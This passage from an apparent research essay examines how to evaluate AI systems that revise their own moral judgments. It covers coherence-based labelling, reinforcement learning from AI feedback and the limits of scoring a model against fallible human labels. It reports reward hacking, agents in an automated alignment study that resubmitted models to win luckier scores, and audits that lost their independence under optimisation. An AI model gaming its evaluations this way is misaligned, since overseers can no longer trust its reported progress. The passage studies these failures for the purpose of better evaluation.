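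The pattern appeared in three training runs, but all three used the same small model. The researchers did not train against a fixed judge, so it is unclear whether self-judging caused these effects or any reward for good argument would have produced them. No person evaluated the trained model's arguments.

### Labels without human answers

Coherence gave a more encouraging result in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei. They asked whether models that have only been through pretraining already contain moral knowledge that a search could bring out without human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels that hangs together best. Each set of labels gets a score:

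score = Σ log *p*(label of case *i* | case *i*, all the other cases and their labels) − penalty for contradictions,

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns. The score is high when the model could guess each label from all the others. Labelling "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both true incurs a penalty.

The program can't try every combination of labels, so it starts by giving a few cases random labels. It then picks a case, proposes a label, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. Suppose a case describes someone who fed a neighbour's dog expired meat. If the program has already labelled several kinds of carelessness towards animals as wrong, the model will give "wrong" a higher probability for this case too, and the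 program will tend to keep that label. The model can then be fine-tuned on the labels it has produced.

The researchers tried this on four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 judgments from Norm Bank, the labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Asked directly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had done little better than chance. On ETHICS, the results depended heavily on the kind of case:

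| Part of ETHICS | Model | Asked directly | Coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

Training the models on their own labels also worked about as well as training them on human labels. On Norm Bank, three of the four models did slightly better with their own labels. On ETHICS, the self-trained models matched the human-trained ones on most tasks.

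The method also reduced some plain errors. Alizadeh and colleagues used 8,094 statements about whether particular groups, such as poor people or immigrants, have particular human rights. Pretrained models got 11.97% of these wrong and chatbots 9.85%, but only 4.1% of the coherent labels were wrong.

### What matching human labels implies

The models had probably already learned from pretraining what people generally say about such cases, and the search found this knowledge. This is a likelier explanation than that models can teach themselves ethics. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the model already represents the concept clearly. They also cite Farquhar and colleagues' criticism that searching for consistency alone may pick out an irrelevant feature of the text. Requiring the labels to predict one another is meant to prevent this, but labels based on a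 widely shared prejudice would easily meet that requirement.

Memorisation may also explain part of the result. ETHICS and Norm Bank were public before any of these models came out, and a model that had memorised the labels could easily predict some of them from the others. This is worth checking because a model as small as Mistral 7B reached 96%.

These results mean that a self-improving loop's agreement score can rise by twenty points or more without any new moral insight. Developers should therefore bring out what the starting model already knows before they measure the loop's progress, so that they don't credit that knowledge to the first few revisions.

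Human labels are still needed to measure how accurate a model's own labels are. Mistral's labels for commonsense morality and utilitarianism both came from a search for coherence, but they matched human labels 96% of the time for commonsense morality and 60% for utilitarianism. Without the human labels, the researchers would not have known this. If coherent labels are good enough for training, a developer with few human judgments could save more of them for testing.

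The program never saw the human labels, but the researchers scored it on the same cases it had labelled, so the tests were only partly separate from the training. The researchers report a separate test split for only one experiment. They trained a reward model on about 199,000 Norm Bank examples without human labels, and it was right on 71.3% to 75.4% of the held-out examples, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. They then used each reward model to train a chat assistant, and report that the assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of comparisons. They don't report who judged the comparisons. The version of the paper in the conference proceedings leaves this experiment out.

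### AI feedback that undid earlier gains

A reward from another model can also fail completely. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, an older and fairly small Google model, on 3,000 ETHICS examples with human labels. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its written justifications, with a separate model for each of the five parts of ETHICS.

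The experiments used two sources of reward. For the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the better of two justifications, and a very small reward model learned to imitate its choices. For the second, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored the justifications directly. The table shows how often the self-trained model's verdicts matched the human labels at each stage.

| Part of ETHICS | Original model | After human labels | Then small reward model | Then direct AI scores |
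|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

The 96.9% on utilitarianism is misleading because the position of the right answer in the data probably revealed which one it was. Even without that result, reinforcement learning erased nearly everything the model had learned about virtue ethics and commonsense morality.

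Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues think the reward was too strict. Even good justifications scored only 0 to 0.3 out of 1, so the model may have learned to give vague answers that scored just as well. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. They may be right, but every score ended within about 1.5 points of the original model's, and reward hacking would more likely have produced different scores. The reinforcement learning may simply have undone the fine-tuning.

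The reward models may also have been unreliable. The one for justice chose the wrong justification in 93.75% of test pairs, according to the labels it was meant to learn. The researchers report this figure as its accuracy, arguing that the justifications labelled as wrong were more detailed and that the model had learned to recognise detail. The reward models' preferences were a poor guide to whether verdicts matched human labels. For deontology, the reward model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 83.2% of the time, although the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 2.7 points lower. For virtue ethics, it showed almost no preference between the fine-tuned model and the one trained on its own rewards, although the latter's accuracy was 22 points lower.

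The test wasn't fully held out, because the justifications used to train the reward models came from ETHICS test cases. But that leak should have raised the final scores, so it can't easily explain why they fell.

Other researchers have since used AI to grade moral reasoning instead of verdicts. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) describes turning the expert rubrics of MoReBench into a reward. Having GPT-5 grade every answer would have cost too much, so a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained to imitate its grading. The smaller model matched GPT-5's grading 87.07% of the time on the benchmark's public cases, but only 69.21% of the time on cases about particular moral theories. A model trained on that reward could gain points wherever the smaller model's grading differs from GPT-5's.

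### Teaching one moral framework

An and Du (2026) asked in *MoralReason* whether a model can learn a moral theory from some scenarios and apply it to others. They started with the 680 disputed MoralChoice scenarios and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide what a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts by duties) and a virtue ethicist would do in each. They kept 171 scenarios on which the theories disagreed. In one, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight but will soon recover. According to Claude's labels, the utilitarian would kill him and the other two would refuse.

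An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for each theory. They used 119 scenarios for reinforcement learning and kept 50 for evaluation. A model gained 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also gained 0.3 points for each word associated with the theory, up to a total of 2.

On the 50 unseen scenarios, the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not raise its score, perhaps because the model already favored it, with a starting score of 0.586.

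These scores are not percentages of correct answers. An and Du calculate how often the model's choices fit each theory, then convert the three rates into shares that add up to 1:

share for theory *f* = exp(*s*ᶠ/τ) / (sum of exp(*s*/τ) over all three theories),

where *s* is the rate for a theory and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates differences. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, rates of 80%, 42% and 38% would give the leading theory a share of about 0.96. The utilitarian model had clearly changed, but 0.964 doesn't mean that it applied the theory correctly in 96% of cases.

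The researchers kept the 50 evaluation scenarios out of training, so the results are better evidence of transfer than scores on familiar cases. However, they also used those scenarios as a validation set to pick the best version of each model. The deontological model's score of 0.657 is its peak, reached halfway through training before it got worse, so it is probably somewhat too high. The evaluation scenarios also come from the same collection as the training scenarios, so a good result shows transfer to new stories of a familiar kind.

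More importantly, Claude, not people, supplied the answers counted as correct. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model follow a theory as Claude applies it, but not that following the theory is an improvement. A model learning utilitarianism earned full marks for choosing to kill the wounded soldier, a verdict that a human panel might well have condemned. Anyone using this method in a moral loop would need held-out human judgments to find out what else training on the chosen theory had changed.

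### Automated researchers with hidden tests

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, described by Chen and colleagues in August 2026, are the closest working example of automated improvement with proper held-out checks. Teams of AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small open model. The ten faults tested included deception, sycophancy, social bias and giving in to requests designed to get round safety training. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

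For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The program combined the results for three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one doesn't improve. An agent therefore couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on another. Developers could combine a model's moral scores for different topics in the same way, so that progress on honesty couldn't offset a lack of progress on the treatment of prisoners.

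The best methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. They did better in nearly all of the separate audits, in which another AI invented new situations and talked to the model over several turns. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, which suggests that a loop needs several different measures to optimise for and a hidden one to check the results.

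The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." Picking the luckiest of twenty revisions exploits chance in the same way, but here the agents did it on purpose. No method that the researchers reported as the best came from confirmed cheating.

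As a safeguard, the researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but their tests could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, without triggering a rejection. A test meant to catch changes in moral judgment could fail in the same way if nobody checks how large a change it can detect.

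In an early test on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 over successive rounds of audits. The unfinished version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, the audits were no longer an independent test.

People had already decided what counted as each fault and how to measure it, so these results don't show that AI agents can discover what is right. Deception, for instance, meant that a model under pressure stated something it knew to be false. The agents looked for better ways to reach a fixed target, whereas a model that revises its moral views may be changing the target. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they could use benchmarks to determine whether a method worked, and they warn that the results may not carry over to problems that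 are hard to supervise.

### How separate were the tests?

The studies kept different things out of training, and a model may have already seen a test even if the test differs from the training data.

| Study | What the researchers tested on | How separate it was | Who supplied the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Three public benchmarks | Different in kind from the training dilemmas | Existing reference morals for the fables; the flip rate needs none |
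| Alizadeh and colleagues | Samples of Norm Bank and ETHICS | The method labelled the test cases without seeing the human labels; the reward model had a separate test split | Crowdworkers and internet users |
| Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues | ETHICS test cases | Some test cases had also supplied material for the reward models | Crowdworkers and internet users |
| An and Du | 50 MoralChoice scenarios | Outside training, but used to choose the best version | Claude Sonnet 4 |
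| Chen and colleagues | One hidden benchmark per fault, plus audits | Hidden from the agents; the audits played no part in choosing the methods tested | Benchmark scoring rules and AI judges |

None of these experiments used private moral cases. Even Anthropic's hidden benchmarks came from published datasets, so they could have been in the models' pretraining data.

The studies also did not run many rounds of self-training on moral questions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues updated the judge during the experiment, but made only two passes over the same dilemmas and never had to decide whether to accept a revision. Liu and colleagues studied many rounds of moral self-correction, but they repeated instructions to a model without retraining it. They think the answers settle because the instructions activate moral concepts inside the model. Their study doesn't show what would happen if the model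 were trained on each round's answers before the next.

The missing experiment looks feasible. Each training run by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took about 24 hours on 32 specialised chips. Ten rounds, each starting from the last, would take about ten days, and three repetitions would take a month. Running the same rounds with a fixed judge would take another month and would show whether self-judging causes the trouble. Collecting the human judgments would take longer, about 2,500 hours of rating for the thousand-case set described earlier, but researchers could use them for both versions of the training loop.

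## Can agreement with present judgments register improvement beyond them?

Suppose researchers run that experiment, and the model's agreement score rises for six rounds, levels off and then starts to fall. The score could be falling because the model improved for a while and then got worse, or because it became a better moral judge than its raters and now disagrees with them wherever they are wrong.

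### The ceiling problem

The argument is short:

1. The agreement score is highest for a model that reproduces every label.
2. Some of the labels are mistaken.
3. So a model that corrects those mistakes scores lower than one that copies them.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is hard to deny for anyone who thinks moral judgments can be right or wrong, since careful people in different centuries have given opposite verdicts on the same conduct. The problem is also separate from the noise ceiling, which exists because raters disagree with one another. A unanimous panel would have no noise ceiling but could still be wrong.

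Medicine has a similar difficulty. Researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with the best available test, as *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* explains. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* points out that an imperfect reference test limits how accurate the new one can appear, which is a particular problem when the new test is meant to be much better. If an established scan is right about 90% of patients and a new blood test is right about all of them, the two agree on 90%, so the blood test appears to be wrong about the other 10%.

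A very high score can be a sign that a model shares the panel's mistakes. If 950 of 1,000 labels are right and a model matches 980, it disagrees with only 20 labels, so it must match at least 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Developers can't make this calculation for a real moral test because they don't know how many labels are right.

### Judges in a slaveholding society

Suppose someone in the American South of the 1850s had collected verdicts on 1,000 cases from a panel of respected judges. Forty of the cases concern slavery. In one, a man hides a family who have escaped from their owner, and the panel judges that he did wrong. A model that matches the panel on every case scores 1,000, while a model that differs only on the forty slavery cases, where it sides with the enslaved people, scores 960. Anyone choosing between them by score would keep the first model.

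Respected judges of the time did say such things. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that at the country's founding, white people in the "civilized" world had treated the justice of enslaving Black people as "an axiom in morals as well as in politics" (reproduced by House Divided). His claim that nobody had thought of disputing it was false, since Pennsylvania had passed a gradual abolition law in 1780. Justices Benjamin Curtis and John McLean also dissented, and Curtis pointed out that free Black men had been able to vote in several states at the founding. A verdict can therefore look unanimous because only some people were allowed to give one.

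An earlier case shows that a ruling may not even record what the judge thought was right. Thomas Ruffin, a North Carolina judge, ruled that a master's power over an enslaved person must be absolute. According to NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*, he began by describing a struggle between "the feelings of the man and the duties of the magistrate", and then admitted that, as a matter of moral right, everyone must privately reject his rule. A developer who took labels from this ruling would have recorded the law instead of Ruffin's moral judgment.

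Rawls's conditions would have disqualified some of these judges. Ruffin was one of the largest planters in two counties and enslaved many people, according to NCpedia, so he had a personal stake. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls also warns against ideologies that treat only one race or class as competent to judge. A panel chosen under these conditions would have included enslaved people and would probably have labeled the forty cases differently. But most of the people in a position to apply the conditions in the 1850s would have considered Taney an excellent judge. People choosing a panel today could be just as confident in their choices and still exclude someone who should be on it.

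### When a rising score means a worse model

In the thousand-case example, 60 verdicts moved into agreement with the panel and 42 moved out. Call these numbers *b* and *c*, and suppose the labels are right on a share *r* of both groups. By the same reasoning as before, the expected net gain in correct verdicts is

(*b* − *c*)(2*r* − 1).

If *r* is 0.9, the revision gained 18 × 0.8 = 14.4 correct verdicts on average. If *r* is 0.4, it lost 3.6 on average, although its score rose by the same amount in both cases. The score and the average number of correct verdicts move in the same direction only when *r* is above 0.5.

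Even that condition is too generous when the labels are more reliable in one group than in the other. Each group then needs its own value of *r*.

| Labels right on the 60 gains | Labels right on the 42 losses | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | +14.4 |
| 40% | 40% | −3.6 |
| 90% | 20% | +73.2 |
| 60% | 90% | −21.6 |

In the third row, the model disagreed with the panel mostly where the panel was wrong, as a model with real moral insight would. In the last row, more than half the labels in each group are right, yet the model got worse while its score rose.

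### Why labels fail near the top of the scale

A model's verdict can move into agreement with the panel's only if the two previously disagreed. As the model improves, it removes the disagreements caused by its own mistakes, but those caused by the panel's mistakes remain. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the model gives the right verdict on all 50, it disagrees with the panel on those 50 cases.

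| Cases on which the model matches the panel | Disagreements | Disagreements that are the model's mistakes | Share on which the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 350 | 88% |
| 850 | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| 900 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 940 | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| 950 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the model that scored 940 learns to predict the panel a little better and switches to the panel's verdict on 12 of the 60 disagreements, picked at random. Its score rises to 952, even though on average it corrects two mistakes and makes ten new ones.

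The shares in the table are the lowest possible, because a model that shares some of the panel's mistakes will have fewer of those mistakes among its disagreements with the panel. But something similar happens on ordinary benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older tests of mathematics, logic, reading and similar skills, on which the best models had stopped improving. On most of the tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures were due to faulty questions or answers. Far more of the faulty questions were badly written than mislabelled. On a moral test, the equivalent of a badly written question would be a story that two careful people read differently.

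Not all of the models' errors came from faulty questions. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", and most of the models failed to work out that "it" was the coffee. So developers can't assume that a model near the top of the scale is right whenever it disagrees with the panel.

Models can also learn the labellers' mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known test sets. For the ImageNet photographs, people confirmed which labels were wrong and agreed on replacements for 1,428 of them. The researchers then ranked 34 models on those photographs alone. NASNet, a large model, came first when scored against the wrong labels and 29th when scored against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller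 model, went from last to first. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed, because the corrected photographs were such a small part of it.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the patterns in people's labelling errors, and that designers may have chosen these models partly for their scores on the faulty test. Their method probably exaggerates the reversal, because they flagged suspicious labels with ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, and so were more likely to find photographs that this family of models gets right. Still, the mechanism is plausible for moral judgments, where people's mistakes tend to follow patterns that a model could learn.

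*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) comes closer to ethics. It tested how well models detect moral language in text. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than human annotators had, and judged the models right and the annotators wrong in most cases. But only one expert did the checking, and noticing that a post is about loyalty or harm is much easier than deciding who is in the right.

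The same arithmetic gives a partial reply to the ceiling problem. When the model matches the panel on 600 cases, at least 350 of the 400 disagreements are the model's own mistakes, so the panel can teach it a great deal and tell whether it is improving, despite being wrong about 50 cases. The reply is weaker for everyday moral cases, where leading models already match the majority about as often as pairs of raters match each other. Machidon and colleagues, who measured this, describe the majority label as a practical point of comparison and not as moral truth. The reply should be stronger for long, untidy stories, where some models have done worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts.

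### A core of secure judgments

When a model is close to its raters, developers can still test it on verdicts that almost nobody expects to withdraw, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Nearly all the labels on such cases should be correct, so a model that stops agreeing with them has almost certainly got worse. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog defends something similar. Under one of his proposals, philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason and try not to reward agreement with their own views. But he would still treat a sufficiently wrong answer as evidence of bad reasoning, just as we would suspect an argument that concluded the Earth is flat.

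The alarm set described earlier has 300 clear cases, a starting score of 294 and a limit of 280. If only three of its labels are wrong, a model that learns the right answers to those cases could lose at most three points, which would lower its score to 291. A model that scores 279 has lost 15 points, so it must have made at least 12 new mistakes.

That reasoning fails if the wrong labels are concentrated on one issue. In the slaveholding society, at least 90% of raters might have agreed about slavery, so cases about it could have counted as clear. Suppose 20 of the 300 cases were about slavery. A model that at first matched the panel on all 20 and then came to reject slavery would drop from 294 to 274 and set off the alarm. Whoever then read the changed verdicts would probably have agreed with the panel.

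Confidence and agreement are therefore not enough to put a judgment in the core. Developers should also ask what the people affected by it would say. One person's objection can't be a veto, since burglars may object to prison, but a judgment that nearly everyone in an affected group rejects is not secure. If the victims can't answer, as with animals, the case is better left out of the core.

They should also leave out verdicts that depend on a doubtful factual belief. Rawls gives the example of the Inquisition, which justified persecuting heretics by saying that their teaching would send more people to hell. He calls the persecution unjust because there was no good evidence for that belief. The verdict on torturing a child for fun doesn't depend on any such belief.

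These filters make mistakes like the one about slavery less likely, but they leave only a small set of very obvious cases. A model could match human judgments on all of them and still be wrong about most questions people argue over. These cases can therefore help detect gross deterioration, but they are almost no help in detecting improvement in a model that already gets them right.

### Frozen labels and revisable ones

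Rawls's fourth test lets a principle overturn a considered judgment, so his method has no ceiling of this kind. The principle should first have passed the other tests, including fitting the judgments as a whole. By that standard, a model's departures from the panel on forty cases deserve more consideration if they follow from a rule that also explains the panel's verdicts on hundreds of other cases.

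But competent judges have to decide whether the principle should override the judgment it conflicts with. If they decide that it should, the label is no longer the standard, and the model shouldn't lose a point for contradicting it. Appealing to Rawls therefore solves the ceiling problem, but the test is no longer fixed.

Developers could instead keep the test and revise its labels, most naturally by asking people to reconsider the cases on which the model and the panel disagree. But on a yes-or-no question, every label that changes will then match the model's answer. The revised model in the running example matched 868 labels and disagreed with 132. If new raters decided those 132 cases by tossing a coin, about 66 labels would flip and the score would rise to about 934, even though the model had not changed and the new labels were random.

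Rechecking some of the agreements too would expose this. Suppose the raters recheck all 132 disagreements and a random 132 of the 868 agreements, without knowing which are which or what the model's verdicts were. If 40 labels flip in the first group and 3 in the second, a full recheck would flip about 20 of the 868 agreements. The corrected score is about 868 + 40 − 20 = 888, compared with 908 if only the disagreements were rechecked. With the coin-tossing raters, rechecking both groups would bring the score down to about 500.

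Vendrow and colleagues used the one-sided method, inspecting by hand only the questions that at least one model got wrong. They acknowledge that this misses any faulty question on which every model gave the expected answer. That may matter little for arithmetic, but on a moral test the method would miss a prejudice that the panel shares with the models.

Changing the standard can also change scores substantially. When the rewriting experiment in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* made the expert rubrics more general, the scores of all 13 models rose by between 16.8 and 20.8 points, although the models had not changed. GPT-5.4, which proposed the rewrites, gained 19.6 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reviewed them, gained 17.3. Both gains were close to the average of 18.4, so neither model seems to have tilted the rubrics much towards its own answers. But a developer who scored the old version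 of a model on the old rubrics and the new version on the new ones would have seen a gain of about 18 points even if the model had not improved.

Frozen labels keep their mistakes, but they allow fair comparisons between versions of a model over many rounds. Developers who revise labels should therefore also keep the original set, score every version against both, and have new raters make the revisions without seeing the model's arguments. A final test still needs cases whose labels nobody has revised in response to this model.

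### The same problem without moral facts

Someone who denies that there are moral facts can't call a label false, but they can still say that the judges would withdraw it on reflection. For example, a panel condemns a man for not speaking at his father's funeral. Later its members learn that he has a severe stammer, or think about it for longer, and most of them take the verdict back. A model that anticipates the second verdict loses a point because it is scored against the first. The formula stays the same, with *r* as the share of labels the judges would keep on reflection.

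Bentham's Bulldog thinks this version of morality would be easier for an AI to get right, because one can check what people would care about under other conditions. Developers can do this for modest changes by giving judges more facts or another week and recording what they decide. But nobody can give judges unlimited time and perfect information, and they might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first.

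This version also implies, uncomfortably, that if some slaveholders reflected for years and still approved of slavery, their labels were correct for them and a model that condemned slavery was mistaken. A defender can reply that reflection is incomplete if it ignores what enslaved people would say. That is sensible, but it makes the standard depend heavily on whose objections the judges have to hear.

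### When the score falls

Suppose two revisions of the same model both fall from 850 matches to 810, each by gaining 20 cases and losing 60. One now gives more weight to the suffering of animals than the panel does, and the other gives less weight to the suffering of old people. By the formula, a revision with this record has lost 32 correct verdicts if *r* is 0.9 and gained 24 if *r* is 0.2. Both revisions get the same score, so evaluators can't tell from the fall alone whether a model's moral judgment has improved or worsened.

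Reading the models' arguments may help, but it is risky. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with the deformed hands that image generators used to draw. Anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, so developers could tell whether they were fixing the problem. Good philosophy is much harder to recognise, and the author worries that AI systems will learn to produce bad arguments that people can't resist. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. That seems true of clarity and rigour. But he concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree, in which case grading their reasoning wouldn't settle who is right.

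Unfamiliar reasons are not a reliable sign of corruption either. Machidon and colleagues asked people and models to choose the moral principles, such as harm or keeping promises, behind their verdicts on everyday cases. For each pair of judges, they divided the number of principles both had picked by the number at least one had picked. This overlap averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, so people differed from one another nearly as much as they differed from the models. The principles a model names may also not be what produced its verdict.

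Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for convergence between different AI systems. If systems that reason very differently reached the same unpopular conclusion, that would be some evidence for it. But today's leading models are not very independent. The three that Machidon and colleagues tested gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, more often than people did, and the principles they chose overlapped by 0.69. They could easily share a mistake learned from similar training.

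Bentham's Bulldog also describes an idea of Carl Shulman's that doesn't initially rely on moral verdicts. Developers would train several systems to reason differently, for instance by giving more weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then ask it about ethics. A good record on such questions would be a reason to take a model's disagreement with the panel more seriously. It wouldn't be decisive, because, as Bentham's Bulldog admits, an excellent forecaster may still start from the wrong moral intuitions.

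The most useful evidence is probably an explanation of the panel's mistake that people can check without trusting the model. Rawls hoped to find an explanation whenever a principle overturned a judgment. If the first revision's explanation is that the panel underestimated how much pain lobsters feel, biologists can examine the evidence. If the second revision's explanation is that old people feel less pain, doctors can test that too. But if a model and its panel agree on every fact and differ only about how much the pain matters, there is no such explanation to check.

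## Can slower judgments or later history test what present judgments cannot?

Developers can't collect verdicts from wiser judges who don't exist yet, but they can test a smaller version of the problem. They can withhold better judgments and train a model on ones they have reason to think are weak, such as people's quick verdicts, a small model's labels or the opinions of an earlier century. If a self-improvement method moves the model towards the better judgments, it might also move a model trained on our best judgments towards something better still. This extrapolation is believable only if the gap between the weak and better judgments in the experiment resembles the gap between us and wiser judges.

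### Quick verdicts and slow ones

Suppose people judge 1,000 cases in thirty seconds each. They then study the facts, hear from both sides, discuss each case and judge it again. In 200 cases, the verdict changes. The developers train a model only on the quick verdicts and hold out the slow ones. A model that merely copies the quick verdicts would match 800 of the slow ones, a seemingly good score, but none of the 200 that changed.

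Those 200 cases are the interesting ones, but developers can't score a model on them alone, because if the questions are yes-or-no, a model that contradicts every quick verdict gets all 200 right.

| Model | Matches on the 200 changed cases | Matches on the 800 unchanged cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every quick verdict | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Contradicts every quick verdict | 200 | 0 | 200 |
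| Contradicts a random fifth of them | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Anticipates some of the changes | 90 | 720 | 810 |

A fairer score is the share of changed cases that the model matches minus the share of unchanged cases that it gets wrong. The first three models in the table score zero. The last scores 45% − 10%, or 35 points, although its total is only ten cases higher than the copier's.

Some verdicts would have changed without any study. If 200 verdicts change after study, but a control group changes 70 when it judges the same cases twice without study, then study probably accounts for only about 130 of the 200, and nobody can tell which ones. Developers can reduce this problem by having two groups deliberate separately and counting a case as changed only if both reach the same new verdict. This also limits the influence of any one persuasive member.

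### An early attempt with factual questions

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), at the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, tried a factual version of this design in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. One careful judgment could take five hours of research, according to Ought's web page for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The team therefore hoped to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and have a program predict the remaining slow ones.

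In one task, people estimated the probability that a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" was true, without looking anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, could revise their answer for another minute, and then had three more minutes. In the other task, they judged claims by American politicians and could search the web. They gave a first answer after 30 seconds and had about eight minutes in all. The team collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

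The programs predicted the held-out slow judgments only slightly better than a program that always answered 50%. The constant program's average squared error was 0.137 on the political claims and 0.138 on the estimates, compared with 0.123 and 0.098 for the best program. One of the two best methods ignored the wording of the questions, which present language models can read, and worked from other people's answers to the same question, so it could not have predicted judgments on a new question.

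The team also tested a program that was given the true answers and predicted that everyone would be fully confident in them. Its errors were 0.242 and 0.216, worse than always answering 50%, because people often stayed unsure or were wrong. Adjusting the predictions for people's usual uncertainty reduced the errors to 0.112 and 0.111. The true answers therefore help predict slow judgments, but only with a correction for the judges' limits. A model with better moral judgment than its judges would need the same correction to score well.

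Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was seriously limited, mainly because the quick and slow judgments were too similar. They recommended tasks where more study improves people's judgments. None of their questions were moral, although they noted that the method does not require questions with factual answers.

### Does deliberation change moral verdicts?

If moral verdicts change as little as those estimates did, the design has almost nothing to score. A person's first verdict may often be the one they would defend after an hour. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* reviews evidence from several fields and finds no solid ground for the common assumption that some answers are beyond intuition. Researchers have often made this assumption when using the theory that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind, which suggests that verdicts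 should change a lot. The paper describes the theory as prominent since the 1960s, and researchers have used it to explain moral decisions.

Some of the apparent evidence that reflection changes moral verdicts is also weak. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, tend to give more utilitarian verdicts, which favour whatever has the best overall results. This may not be because they reflect and correct a first intuition, since *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2015) found that puzzles without an obvious intuitive answer predicted those verdicts just as well. High and low scorers may instead have different moral views from the start. To learn what reflection does, developers need the same person's verdict before and after it.

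A pilot with 100 cases would show whether enough verdicts change. Developers should also ask the judges again a few months later, because it's unclear how often a changed verdict lasts. If someone changes their mind in a discussion and changes it back at home, the discussion may only have pressured them.

No AI system under test should take part in the discussion. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes how a very capable AI might know that people's answer to a question would depend on how it explained the question. Labels from a discussion that included such an AI could contain the model's own opinion.

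If five people each spend two hours on a case, collecting slower judgments on 300 cases takes 3,000 hours. If a fifth of the verdicts change, a model's score on those 60 cases has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points. Giving a model more time is far cheaper. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares instant and slower verdicts from five leading models, and repeating its 3,000 calls takes about an hour and costs around $30. But slower verdicts from the model under test can't serve as the held-out answers, because they are what the developers want to check.

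This design uses the judgments people reach after the developers pay them to study a case, instead of their immediate ones. The test can be only as accurate as those later judgments, which still contain any errors that study doesn't correct. A panel of planters in the 1850s could have spent a week discussing the man who hid an escaped family and still condemned him.

### Weak teachers and strong students

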